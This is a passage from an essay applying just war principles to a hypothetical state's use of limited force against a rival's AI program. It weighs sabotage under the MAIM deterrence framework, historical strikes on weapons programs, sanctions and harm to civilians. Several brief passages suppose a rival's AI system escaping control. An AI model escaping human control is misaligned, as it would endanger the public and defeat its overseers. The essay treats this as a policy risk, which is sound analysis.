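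Hurka also limits what a government may count in the comparison. The United States might have done more good by spending the cost of the 1991 Gulf War on development aid to Africa, but aid would not have freed Kuwait, so it does not show that the war failed the test of last resort. Some benefits don't count either, so if A's companies win B's customers after a missile strike, A cannot use their profits to justify the strike.

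Hurka calls deterring other states a conditional cause, which cannot justify a war alone but can add to the justification once the state has another cause. Argentina's invasion of the Falklands in 1982 gave Britain a just cause, but the islands had so few people that deterring future aggressors may have done more than defending them to make the war proportionate. If B's program gives A a just cause, A may therefore also count the effect of deterring some State C that is considering a similar program, but that effect cannot itself supply the just cause.

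Finally, A can't defend the cyber operation by saying that it is better than a missile strike A has no right to launch. In Hurka's view, a state likewise can't defend a destructive war by saying that it would otherwise fight an even worse one without just cause.

### What success means for limited force

Hurka sees no need for a separate test of success. If an attack has little chance of achieving anything, its expected benefit is small and its harm is disproportionate. Brunstetter and Megan Braun keep the test and make it harder to pass, since they count limited force that leads to war as a failure.

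Their looser version of last resort still requires a state to rule out police measures, such as gathering more intelligence, freezing money and working with other governments. They worried that American officials had let this requirement lapse. Drone strikes made larger military operations less necessary, but killing suspected terrorists by drone had become the default tactic, and nobody checked whether the strikes themselves were a last resort. Cyber operations could also become a default tactic used without this check, because they are deniable and put none of the attacker's soldiers at risk.

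A government can also define success too narrowly. A's generals can tell whether the missiles hit the building, and its hackers can tell whether the training run stopped, but neither result shows that a disaster has become less likely, which was A's goal. According to The Strategy Bridge, Brunstetter thinks limited force should aim to contain an evil without toppling the regime behind it. On that view, a delay can count as success if it makes people safer.

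Brunstetter and Megan Braun discussed strikes to stop a state from getting nuclear weapons and asked what it would take to keep the threat from returning, but they left the question open. The history of attacks on weapons programs provides some evidence.

### Osirak

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nuclear reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had bought from France. Supporters of preventive strikes have cited the raid ever since. The usual account is that it may have kept Saddam Hussein from having a nuclear weapon by the 1991 Gulf War.

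The political scientist Dan Reiter disputed this account in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*. He argued that the reactor was not well equipped to make plutonium for a bomb, and that illegal production would probably have led to a cutoff of supplies. If he is right, Israel destroyed a reactor that was unlikely to give Iraq a bomb soon.

Iraq also tried much harder after the raid. RealClearWorld's *The New Conventional Wisdom on Osirak?* (2012) repeats Reiter's figures, which show the nuclear program growing from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The work also went underground. Some growth might have come anyway, since Iraq was at war with Iran for most of the 1980s, but the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that the raid discouraged Saddam.

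Drawing on new Iraqi sources, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* that the raid triggered a secret nuclear weapons program where none had existed, but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. The new program was grossly inefficient, yet within a decade Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. She concludes that preventive attacks can increase the long-term risk from the state they target.

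The Duelfer Report, the official American investigation of Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion, gave the raid a smaller role. According to the passage quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005), the destruction of the reactor and Iraq's failure to replace it pushed Iraq into a more secret uranium enrichment program by the mid-1980s. Israel directly caused only the destruction. History News Network's *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*, on the other side of the debate, holds that the strike devastated Iraq's nuclear program, but it too says the strike hardened Saddam's desire to lead a nuclear nation.

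There is wide agreement that the raid destroyed a reactor and made Saddam more determined. The dispute is over whether the time gained was worth the secrecy that followed. This is hard to settle, partly because Iraq's program ended for a different reason. Saddam invaded Kuwait, lost the 1991 war and had to admit UN inspectors, who dismantled what they found. If he had not invaded, the raid might now be the standard example of a strike that backfired.

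Reiter also studied other preventive attacks and concluded that they "generally fail", according to Duck of Minerva, a blog on international relations. The evidence is thin because such attacks are relatively rare, as Fuhrmann points out in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. There is also at least one strong counterexample. In 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was building in secret, and Syria is not known to have started again. A state with one reactor, heavy foreign help and few scientists of its own may be easier to stop.

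### Stuxnet and the strikes on Iran

Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, changed the speed of centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant until some of them broke. David Albright and two colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that year that Stuxnet may have destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges. Iran soon replaced them, and its production of enriched uranium rose over the same period, according to inspectors' figures.

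Supporters can reply that production would have risen faster without the attack. The journalist David Sanger reported that American officials also wanted to persuade Israel that it did not need to bomb Iran. If Stuxnet helped to prevent an air war in those years, counting broken centrifuges understates the good it did. Ivanka Barzashka, writing in the *RUSI Journal* in 2013, doubted even the modest estimates of its effect and thought the attack might have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses it could then fix.

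The bombing of June 2025 was much larger. Israel began attacking on June 13, and on June 22 American aircraft bombed Iran's enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and its nuclear complex at Isfahan. President Trump said the sites had been "obliterated". A leaked early assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay to Iran's nuclear program at a few months, while the Pentagon said in July that it was one to two years.

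Officials of a single government, with satellites and spies, therefore gave estimates that differed severalfold for the delay the attack had caused. Forecasting the delay before an attack is harder. In December 2024, six months before the attack, *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran’s nuclear programme* (Messmer, 2024) cited Osirak as a warning about the risks of miscalculation.

The material that mattered most may have survived the bombing. International inspectors estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade, when Israel attacked. They had known a good deal about Iran's stockpile before the strikes, but afterward they could not verify where this uranium was. The attackers therefore lost information they would need to judge the remaining threat.

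Nobody can cite the short campaign against Iran's nuclear program in June 2025 as a case in which force settled the matter for years, because a new war with Iran began eight months later, in February 2026. The date of that war doesn't by itself show how much of the program was left, since governments go to war for several reasons at once.

### How an AI program differs from a nuclear one

Unlike a centrifuge, a trained model is a file that can be copied. If B keeps a copy in another city, A can destroy the data center and B will still have the model. B's engineers will also remember how they trained it, and much of the underlying research is public. The strikes on Iran suggest how much this matters, since even Iran's uranium, which nobody can copy, may have survived them.

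Chips are a better target for a lasting effect. Iraq couldn't replace a French reactor by itself, and B may be unable to replace advanced chips if it depends on foreign factories. But unlike a reactor, a data center can switch jobs quickly, so B can make up for losses by taking chips from other users.

Suppose B's project uses 30 percent of the country's computing power and A destroys 40 percent of the national total, including everything the project had. If B's government takes over the remaining 60 percent and gives the project 90 percent of it, the project ends up with 54 percent of the original total. A would have damaged B's economy and enlarged the project it meant to stop. The reorganization would take time, and B's companies would hate it, but a government that has just come under attack can demand such sacrifices.

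A short delay can also matter more for AI than for Iraq's nuclear program, because AI moves faster. Iraq needed a decade to approach a bomb, so a few months' delay would have made little difference. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney estimate that China was only about six months behind the United States from 2022 to 2025. When the gap is that small, a six-month delay could decide who leads. This favors limited force if A fears domination, but being ahead of B protects A much less if it fears an accident.

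Osirak is most relevant to AI here because nuclear and AI programs can both go into hiding. Large data centers are easy to see now because of their size and power demand. After a strike, B would have more reason to hurry, and good reason to spread its chips among smaller sites or put them underground. A would then know less about B's program.

### Whether sabotage would delay an AI program

MAIM depends on the claim in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) that AI projects are fragile and fairly easy to sabotage. In a reply posted below Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of the thesis argued more precisely that states can watch and cripple any project that needs a vast concentration of computing power, as all current large-scale development does. The defender added that an intelligence recursion would probably take months, and that rivals could notice and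 disrupt it.

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would be so reliable. A nuclear warhead that reaches a city is almost certain to devastate it, while attacks on AI projects are still largely theoretical. A cyberattack may not stop development completely, and a state can rebuild a data center or move the training elsewhere. Researchers are also learning to split training between sites. They note that this uncertainty also weakens the threat of sabotage, since a government that doubts it will work has less reason to risk reprisals.

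RAND analyst Michael Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. His objection applies to stopping a whole national effort. State A is considering a single data center, which is a far easier target, but destroying it would accomplish much less.

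The growth of computing power limits the effect further. Suppose B has 100 units of computing power, doubles the total every year, and loses 90 units to an attack. If its suppliers deliver on schedule, B installs another 100 units over the next twelve months and is back to 100 after about eleven. Three years after the attack it has 710 units instead of 800. Without the attack it would have reached 710 only about two months earlier.

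The numbers in this example are invented, and it leaves out the experiments that B could not run while short of chips. It also relies on investors and insurers continuing to pay for expensive buildings that someone might bomb. Still, it shows why even a very destructive attack on computing power might cause a delay of only months, as long as the chip factories keep working.

Attacking those factories would cause a longer delay, but it would work best years in advance, before B had installed the chips it needs. The evidence that B's program is dangerous would be weakest then. By the time A has good evidence, B may already be running most of those chips. A is therefore unlikely to have a strong just cause and a good chance of success at the same time, and people who propose early strikes rarely explain how A could meet both tests.

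A defender of MAIM could answer some of this by proposing that states agree to keep their computing power concentrated, declare how much they have and what they use it for, and leave it unhardened, so that each can still disable the others' projects. That might keep sabotage effective. But if A and B can agree to leave their data centers exposed to each other, they can probably also agree on inspections or limits, and A would find it harder to claim that sabotage was its last resort.

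A could sometimes achieve the same end more mildly by stealing B's model. The same defender suggests that theft is arguably a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two sides. If A fears domination, a stolen copy might protect it without damaging any machines. But if A fears that B will lose control of the system, theft makes matters worse, because two states would then have a system that might escape.

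The value of even a successful delay depends on how people use the time. A could spend a year on safety research and negotiation, but B might spend it moving its project onto military bases and cutting back on tests, having learned that an unfinished system makes it a target. Both countries could then be in greater danger of an accident than before the attack.

### Export controls and sanctions

Export controls do no physical damage, and a government can lift them quickly. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The effect is hard to measure because nobody can observe how China would have done with free access to the same chips.

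Some evidence suggests that the controls hurt. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. But Wildeford and Delaney estimate that Chinese companies stayed only about six months behind for most of the time the controls were in force. Smuggling helped them. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated for CNAS that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

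That range is wide enough that A may not know how many chips get past its own customs officers. If it doesn't, it has not exhausted the milder measure. Better inspections in its own ports might keep as many chips from B as boarding a ship would, without threatening a foreign crew with guns.

Controls on chip sales can also backfire, much as the strike on Osirak did. A state that cannot buy chips has a strong reason to learn to make them, and once it can, the controls stop working. But learning usually takes years, because chips are among the hardest products in the world to manufacture. A delay of several years with little loss of life would be much better than any result we could expect from a missile strike, given the evidence.

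Wider sanctions have a longer and more disputed record. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, who compiled the best-known database of sanctions, judged about a third of the cases at least partly successful. The political scientist Robert Pape examined an earlier edition, which counted 40 successes in 115 cases, and accepted only five of the 40, or about 4 percent of all the cases.

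Much of the difference comes from how each side defines success. Pape counted a case only if sanctions achieved the aim without help from military force, while Elliott and her colleagues credited sanctions that contributed to the result. Pape's definition is closer to what A needs when it asks whether sanctions could replace an attack. The figure from Elliott and her colleagues is more relevant if A would combine sanctions with talks and other pressure.

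Even if sanctions had only a 4 percent chance of persuading B to abandon its program, the low figure, they would remove about 4 percent of the danger, which is not much less than the cyber operation would. But neither figure applies directly to B, which would resist harder than most governments under sanctions because it might consider the program vital. Sanctions can also kill people, and A would have to count those deaths against them.

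### Talks and resilience

In September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for dealing with AI incidents. Such a channel might clear up a false alarm. If A's satellites photograph trucks delivering chips to a new building in B, an official can ask about the building before anyone plans an attack on it. B may lie, but A can check the answer against its other intelligence. The channel can't stop either side from training anything, and it is too new for anyone to have measured its effect.

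Force might also destroy this alternative. If B discovers that A has been sabotaging its training runs, B's officials are unlikely to keep telling A about their accidents. When A estimates the benefit of an attack, it therefore has to subtract the value of any talks the attack would end. This loss is easy to miss because damage reports don't include it.

Resilience lowers the harm a rival's AI could do without interfering with the rival's program. Frelinger and Mueller modeled their Rideout strategy on the developments that stabilized the Cold War's nuclear rivalry. The strategy would deter conflict over AI without disrupting American progress, and give leaders as many options as possible for living in a world with advanced AI.

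Mazarr has a similar proposal, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, and *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* gives it four parts:

- The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress.
- The United States would learn as much as it could about AI programs in China and elsewhere, and watch for systems that might escape control.
- The United States would keep investing in AI so that it never fell decisively behind.
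- Society would become harder to hurt, through stronger cybersecurity, protected infrastructure, spare capacity, and data centers that are dispersed and defended.

Mazarr also rejects the comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence. He thinks the Cold War never became a direct war because each side could retaliate after any first strike, whereas MAIM relies on a constant threat to strike first. He wants to protect the AI systems and other tools that a state would need to respond to an attack.

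His proposal depends on his forecast that superintelligence will emerge through a thousand small steps, unevenly across fields, with many advantages taking years to become useful. If he is right, A has time to adapt and faces no single date on which it loses everything. Hendrycks and Khoja fear a recursion that would turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming advantage, and stronger firewalls would be poor protection against that. Resilience is also of limited use if B's system escapes and is far more capable than anything A has, but it would help much more with the smaller incidents that are likely to come first.

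A can use both resilience and force, but it must judge force by what it adds to the milder measures. If better defenses and talks reduced the chance of disaster from 10 percent to 6, the expected deaths would fall from 1 million to 600,000. A missile strike that removed 15 percent of the remaining danger would then avoid 90,000 expected deaths, compared with 150,000 if A had done nothing else first.

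### State A's estimates

A's analysts still assume a 10 percent chance of a disaster that would kill 10 million people. They estimate that seizing the chips would cut that chance by 1 percent of its value, the cyber operation by 5 percent and the missile strike by 15 percent. The strike would therefore lower the chance from 10 percent to 8.5 percent. The last column of the table shows the results if the true chance is only 2 percent.

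| Measure | Cut in the chance of disaster | Chance that remains | Expected deaths avoided, 10 percent threat | Expected deaths avoided, 2 percent threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizing the chips | 1 percent of its value | 9.9 percent | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Cyber operation | 5 percent of its value | 9.5 percent | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Missile strike | 15 percent of its value | 8.5 percent | 150,000 | 30,000 |

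The strike looks by far the most effective option, but it would leave 85 percent of the danger in place, so officials who promise that it would "stop" B's program are overstating its effect. The last-resort condition also requires A to compare the options with one another. The strike would avoid 100,000 more expected deaths than the cyber operation, and only this additional benefit can justify the additional harm it would do.

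The figure of 15 percent already includes the chance that the strike backfires. Suppose the danger falls by 25 percent if B rebuilds in the open and rises by 25 percent if B hides its program and hurries, as Iraq did. If the analysts think there is an 80 percent chance that B rebuilds in the open, the danger falls by 15 percent on average (0.8 × 25 − 0.2 × 25). If they think the two responses are equally likely, the average change is zero, and the strike has no benefit to weigh against the people it kills.

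A can't determine from history which odds to use. Osirak makes the hidden program seem quite likely, Syria makes it seem less so, and neither Iraq nor Syria had a model that it could simply copy to another disk. An honest analyst would therefore present the 15 percent as the middle of a wide range that includes negative numbers. The estimates for the two smaller measures are uncertain too, but losing one shipment of chips would give B less reason to hide its whole program.

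By these estimates, a milder measure could reduce the danger as much as the strike even if it would probably fail. Suppose B had a one in five chance of accepting an agreement on inspections, and the agreement would remove three-quarters of the danger. Proposing it would cut the overall chance of disaster by 15 percent, as much as the strike would, without killing anyone. If the strike would also end the negotiations, A would lose as much safety as it gained.

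## Counting the harm to people outside the program

State A's analysts estimate that a missile strike would avoid 150,000 expected deaths, but that figure leaves out the people the strike would kill. Some would be working at the data center, and others might be patients in a hospital that keeps its records there. The just war principles that protect such people are discrimination, which governs whom and what an attacker may aim at, and proportionality.

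### Why limited force calls for more care than war

A state that uses limited force in peacetime has fewer legitimate targets than an army at war, because the other side's soldiers aren't fighting anyone. State A wants to stop a computation, so its natural targets are machines. Few of the people near those machines are liable to be killed, so A has to count nearly every death as harm to a bystander.

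In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer argues that soldiers attacking a legitimate target must try to reduce the harm to civilians, not just regret it, and must accept some danger to themselves in doing so. Missiles and malicious code put hardly any of A's own people in danger, so A would have to give up something else, perhaps by choosing a less effective attack or forgoing surprise.

The law of war requires an attacker to warn civilians of an attack that may affect them, unless circumstances do not permit it. Two hours' warning would let the night shift leave B's data center, but it would also let an engineer copy the model. If A's aim is to destroy the chips, that warning would not let B save them, because B can't move tens of thousands of chips in two hours. A's only reason not to warn would then be that a warning might help B's air defenses.

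Limited force calls for extra care partly because it responds to a smaller wrong than war does, which is the reason Brunstetter and Megan Braun emphasize. A government considering limited force can also often wait a week for better information, whereas an army that holds its fire in battle may lose. Finally, people in a war zone may have moved away from likely targets, and their hospitals may have prepared for power cuts, but nobody in B expects an attack.

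Someone who fears superintelligence could reply that this danger is worse than most wars. That affects how much harm would be proportionate, but A must still look for a less harmful way to act.

### One building with many users

A commercial data center is harder to classify than a factory that makes artillery shells, because it may run an army's intelligence software, store a hospital's patient records and host a food-delivery app on the same day. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* notes that cloud companies, which rent out computing over the internet, serve both armed forces and critical national infrastructure. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a $9 billion contract with the US military.

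Under the law of war, a building is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Its present and intended future uses can both count. The prevailing view is that attackers who are in doubt must treat the building as civilian. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis, applies these tests to data centers and finds that one running an army's AI systems qualifies, while one that only trained a military model in the past does not.

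B's data center doesn't fit these categories well, because it is training a system that B's army might use in two years or might never use. A target's contribution to military action has to be actual and discernible, not speculative. From what A knows, the building is probably civilian, and A could not lawfully bomb it even in a war. The law of war has no rule permitting attacks on civilian buildings because their contents are dangerous. The argument that the program is dangerous whatever the army does with it could therefore be a good moral argument, but it would not make the attack lawful. The main treaty on the subject instead gives extra protection to dams and nuclear power stations.

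A also can't avoid these rules by calling its strike "short of war". According to Just Security, an international armed conflict begins when one state engages in hostilities with another, so the law of war would apply from A's first missile.

Suppose B's army does use one of the building's four halls, and a hospital network uses another. The United States and Israel hold that if an attacker can't hit one part without damaging the rest, the whole building is a military objective, and the hospital's ruined servers don't count as civilian damage. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that they do count, and that the attacker must look for a way to spare them. Under both views, A has to count patients who foreseeably die because their records are gone.

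The ICRC's view suits limited force better. The hospital did not harm B's neighbors by renting space next to the army, and its managers may not know who the other tenants are.

Lawyers agree that an attacker doesn't have to count mere inconvenience. If people in Dubai can't reach their bank accounts, for example, the attacker may ignore this unless it leads to physical harm such as severe hunger. The rule may be reasonable for a commander in the middle of a war, but it is too narrow for a government deciding in peacetime whether to attack at all. A family that can't pay its rent for a month has been harmed. This harm matters far less than a death, but an attack might inflict it on a million families at once.

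Outsiders can rarely find out which services a data center supports. The law requires an attacker to consider only the harm it could foresee, but an attacker can foresee that a large commercial data center probably has clinics or utilities among its customers, even if it can't name them. It should therefore widen its estimate of the harm rather than enter zero.

Some of those customers may be in other countries, and so may the machines. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns that the cloud services an army relies on may run in neutral states, and that attacking them there could widen the conflict. If B's program rents computers in State C, A would be considering an attack on a country it has no quarrel with.

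### The Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centers

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. According to the company's statement in The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026), the strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and in some cases firefighting caused water damage.

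AWS divides each region into zones with separate power and cooling, so that customers' services can keep running if one zone fails. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the strikes took two of the three UAE zones offline at the same time, a failure the system was not designed to withstand.

Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank temporarily lost its mobile app and contact center, and Emirates NBD had trouble with phone banking, according to Tech Newsday's *Drone strikes hit AWS data centres in UAE*. The investment firm Sarwa and the payments firm Hubpay also had problems before restoring their core services. The ride-hailing and delivery company Careem was fully working again by Tuesday, March 3.

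Among the early reports, IBTimes UK's *Amazon AWS Data Centres Hit by Iranian Drone Strikes* describes millions of people waking up unable to pay for a taxi or check their bank balance. But the banks called the problems intermittent, and The National cautioned that the damage at AWS might not have caused them. Reuters later reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the AWS outages did affect some banking operations.

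The most lasting harm was the loss of data. A second zone in Bahrain failed in April, which took the whole region offline. On September 15, AWS announced that it could not recover data customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). Most customers had moved before the losses became permanent. More than seven months after the strikes, EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that AWS had still not restored service in Bahrain and parts of the UAE.

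A company with copies of its data elsewhere might lose a day or two, while one without them could lose its data for good. B would surely keep a second copy of its most valuable model, but a small clinic might not keep a second copy of its records. A's strike could therefore wipe out the clinic's files and still leave B with the model.

### How lawyers judged the targets

Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they targeted the Bahrain site because AWS hosts US military work there. AWS declined to comment. An Air Force contractor quoted by Tom's Hardware said classified government work stays in facilities in the United States, although the strikes may have affected some contractor data. The Intercept (2026) found it unclear whether the damaged sites were used for military purposes.

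In *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026), Luke Moffet and Alannah Travers of Queen's University Belfast call the strikes likely war crimes because there was no public sign of military use. They add that even if an army had used the servers, a drone can't pick out the army's data from everyone else's. They also warn that hospitals, water supplies and electricity may depend on data centers like these. That is a serious risk, but the failures that companies reported were mostly in banking, payments and transport.

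Just Security was more cautious, concluding that no one can tell from the public facts whether the strikes were lawful. If no army was using the sites or almost certain to use them, the strikes were illegal attacks on civilian objects. If one was, their lawfulness depends on what Iran knew and what harm it could expect. Buzatu (2026), in *Bombing Clouds*, likewise thinks that commercial data centers may be military objectives in some circumstances. SMEX, a digital rights group, holds that they should not be lawful targets at all, but also urges governments and companies to take precautions to keep them from becoming lawful targets.

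Most of this disagreement is about what to conclude when evidence is missing, but the law clearly requires an attacker to establish a building's role before attacking it. Iranian state television instead said the purpose of the attack was "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy. The same requirement applies to State A, which might be tempted to bomb first and then use the wreckage to prove that the program was dangerous.

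Iran's strikes on AWS took place during a war. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran on February 28, Iran was firing hundreds of drones and missiles at neighboring states, and on March 5 American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centers in Tehran, as Lawfare notes. The strikes on AWS are useful evidence of how bombing a data center affects civilians, but they are not a precedent for limited force, because Iran did not carry them out as an alternative to war.

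The aftermath also suggests that a second round of strikes would do more harm. *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, a Reuters story in the Times of Israel, reports that the UAE is considering dispersed and underground sites for a large AI project. If B dispersed its sites, A would have to attack more places, each with people living nearby.

### Malware that spreads

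A cyber operation can harm bystanders without physical destruction. In June 2017, attackers hid destructive code, later named NotPetya, in an update to accounting software that many Ukrainian businesses used. The American and British governments blamed Russia's military. The code spread from company to company through ordinary network connections and crippled the Danish shipping line Maersk and the American drug maker Merck, among many others. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion.

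NotPetya also reached Heritage Valley, a Pennsylvania hospital group that had no part in the conflict in Ukraine. According to the US Justice Department, Heritage Valley lost the use of its surgery, radiology and cardiology systems for about a week.

Stuxnet, the usual counterexample, infected around 100,000 computers, but it checked for a particular arrangement of industrial equipment before doing damage and left nearly all the other machines working. Careful design can limit the harm a good deal. But A has to judge its code before releasing it, without having seen every network the code might reach. Training software is also less distinctive than a centrifuge plant, since many companies use the same chips and programs for harmless work.

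### Deaths from sanctions

The best-known recent estimate of deaths associated with sanctions makes it hard to count broad sanctions among the mildest hostile measures, although sanctions destroy nothing and officials tend to rank them that way. *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality* (Francisco Rodríguez, Silvio Rendón and Mark Weisbrot, The Lancet Global Health, 2025) examined death rates in 152 countries from 1971 to 2021. It estimated that unilateral sanctions, which states impose without the UN, are associated with about 564,000 deaths a year, with a margin of error from roughly 368,000 to 761,000. This is similar to the toll of armed conflict. About half of the people who died were children under five.

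Nobody can run an experiment on this question, so the three economists used several statistical methods to separate the effect of sanctions from other causes. For example, they gave more weight to unsanctioned countries that resembled the sanctioned ones and checked whether death rates rose before sanctions began or only afterward.

The main criticism of studies like this is that governments impose sanctions on countries already suffering from civil wars, coups or terrible rulers, which also kill people. Reweighting corrects only for differences that researchers can measure. Researchers also disagree about which sanctions cause the harm. Rodríguez and his colleagues found no clear effect from UN sanctions, while Jerg Gutmann, Matthias Neuenkirch and Florian Neumeier found in *Sanctioned to Death?* (2021) that UN sanctions shortened lives more than American ones did.

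Iraq is another reason for caution. A 1999 survey suggested that about half a million additional children had died there during UN sanctions. In *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq* (2017), Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli argued that Saddam Hussein's government had rigged the figures, since surveys after his fall showed no such rise in child deaths.

The estimate of 564,000 is therefore shaky, and it mostly covers countries poorer than one that could build a superintelligence. But A's sanctions could do great harm even if their effects were much smaller. Suppose B has 100 million people, of whom 800,000 die in a normal year. If broad sanctions raised the number of deaths by 0.1 percent, they would kill 800 people a year, many of them sick, old or very young.

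Broad sanctions may also be worse in kind than a strike that kills the same number of people. *A Peaceful, Silent, Deadly Remedy* (1999), by the philosopher Joy Gordon, compares them to a siege because they hurt ordinary people first and leaders last. If A plans to make B's citizens miserable until they put pressure on their government, A is using their suffering as a means, whereas bombing a data center can achieve its aim without hurting anyone.

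A defender of sanctions could say that they only withhold trade, and that B's government decides who goes without. This is a fair defense of A's refusal to sell its own chips, but it is much weaker if A also threatens foreign banks and shipping lines so that nobody else will sell B medicine.

Targeted sanctions avoid most of this harm. A could freeze the assets of the company that trains B's system, ban its executives from traveling and stop it from buying advanced chips, without restricting food or medicine. People outside the program can still be harmed. Human Rights Watch found in 2019 that banks were refusing to handle lawful sales of medicine to Iran because they feared breaking American rules. Even so, freezing one company's accounts should kill far fewer people than an embargo on a whole economy.

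Targeted sanctions are milder than a missile strike, but broad sanctions might not be, so the test of last resort can't be applied by ranking measures by how conspicuous they are.

### Zero, five and fifty

A's analysts estimate how many people each measure would kill directly, excluding deaths in any war that followed. They expect no deaths from seizing the chips in A's own port. They expect the missile strike to kill 50 people, about 40 at the data center and 10 elsewhere when services fail.

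The analysts expect an average of five deaths from the cyber operation, because they think there is a 99 percent chance that nobody would die and a 1 percent chance that the code would spread to hospitals and kill 500.

| Measure | Expected direct deaths | Deaths avoided per direct death, 10 percent threat | Deaths avoided per direct death, 2 percent threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizing the chips | 0 | No direct deaths | No direct deaths |
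| Cyber operation | 5 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Missile strike | 50 | 3,000 | 600 |

On rights-based views, a person has a right not to be killed, and a benefit to other people doesn't cancel it. A therefore can't justify a measure just by adding up lives, although every measure would easily pass that test. A surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to give organs to five dying ones, even though four more people would live. The patients who might die in the cyber operation have also done nothing to lose their right, so they can object to the operation however many strangers it would save.

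Most rights theorists allow an exception, the lesser-evil justification, which McMahan calls a necessity justification. Many think it applies more readily when the death is a side effect, as it would be here, than when the killer needs the victim, as the surgeon does. Some absolutists reject the exception and would not consider any number in the table high enough to justify the death.

For everyone else, the justification depends heavily on whether the strike would actually save lives. The deaths at the data center would be close to certain, while the figure of 150,000 lives saved is an estimate whose range includes negative numbers. If the strike backfired, A would have killed 50 people and prevented no evil. The cyber operation is easier to justify because it would probably kill nobody.

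One way to take the patients' objection seriously is to ask whether the operation makes each of them safer. Suppose A and B together have 400 million people, and a disaster would kill 10 million of them at random. If the chance of disaster is 10 percent, each person has a 1 in 400 risk of dying in it. The cyber operation removes 5 percent of that danger, which lowers each person's risk by 1 in 8,000. If the operation endangers 100,000 hospital patients in B, each has a 1 in 20,000 risk of dying from it. Every patient is safer on balance, and A could reasonably tell them so.

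But if the true chance of disaster is 2 percent, the operation lowers each patient's risk by only 1 in 40,000. A would then put the patients in more danger than the program did. If A's real fear is domination, the patients would also gain little or nothing, since B's rule over A would not threaten B's own citizens in the same way.

This reasoning does much less to justify the missile strike. If 100 people work the night shift and 40 of them die, no plausible reduction in the risk of a disaster makes up for that from the workers' point of view. A would have to rely entirely on the lesser-evil justification. It would also have to show that the additional danger the strike removes, compared with the cyber operation, justifies 45 additional deaths.

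Someone who overrides another person's right usually owes that person compensation. The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker who breaks into a locked cabin to survive a blizzard and burns the furniture to keep warm. The hiker does nothing wrong, but he owes the owner for the damage. A would likewise owe the families of the people it killed, and it could hardly pay them while denying responsibility.

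## Estimating the risk that limited force leads to war

State A's count of 50 direct deaths leaves out any deaths that State B's response might cause. If B answered the missile strike with missiles of its own, the two states could be at war within days, and hundreds of thousands of people could die. Even a small chance of such a war matters more than the 50 deaths A counted.

### The presumption against escalation

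Brunstetter's chapter "The Probability of Escalation Principle," in his 2021 book, is about the danger that limited force leads to war. He bases his escalation test on what he calls the presumption against escalation, a strong moral reluctance to move from the narrow destruction of limited force to the wide destruction of war.

Brunstetter distinguishes five types of escalation: initiator, regional, on the ground, prospective and retaliatory. Retaliation by B is A's most obvious worry, but A could also escalate. If the cyber operation failed, the officials who approved it would want to try something else, and the missile strike would still be an option.

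He also discusses how a state can signal that it doesn't intend to start a war. Such a signal is hard to combine with secrecy. A could tell B's ambassador that it will hit only one building, but it can't give the same assurance about a covert cyber operation without admitting to it. If B's engineers find the code, they have to guess whether it is A's whole plan or the start of a larger attack.

The chapter limits the humanitarian exception to interventions that protect innocent people from worsening violence, and even then the intervening state must follow Brunstetter's rules for the aftermath of limited force. There is no such violence in B, so A's fear of a runaway superintelligence doesn't really fit the exception.

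### A separate test or part of proportionality

If proportionality already covers the risk of war, as Frowe argues, the presumption matters only when it forbids force that proportionality permits. Suppose a strike would avoid 300,000 expected deaths but have a 20 percent chance of starting a war that would kill 1 million people. The expected deaths from war are 200,000, fewer than the strike would avoid, so proportionality permits it. Someone who accepts the presumption could still object that a 20 percent chance of war is too high.

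The best argument for saying so is that governments estimate badly. Officials who want to strike will tend to overstate the benefit and understate the risk, and wars often turn out far worse than the people who started them expected. But a proportionality test can allow for this too, by requiring a margin. If the expected benefit had to be at least twice the expected harm, the strike in this example would need to prevent 400,000 deaths, and it would fail the test.

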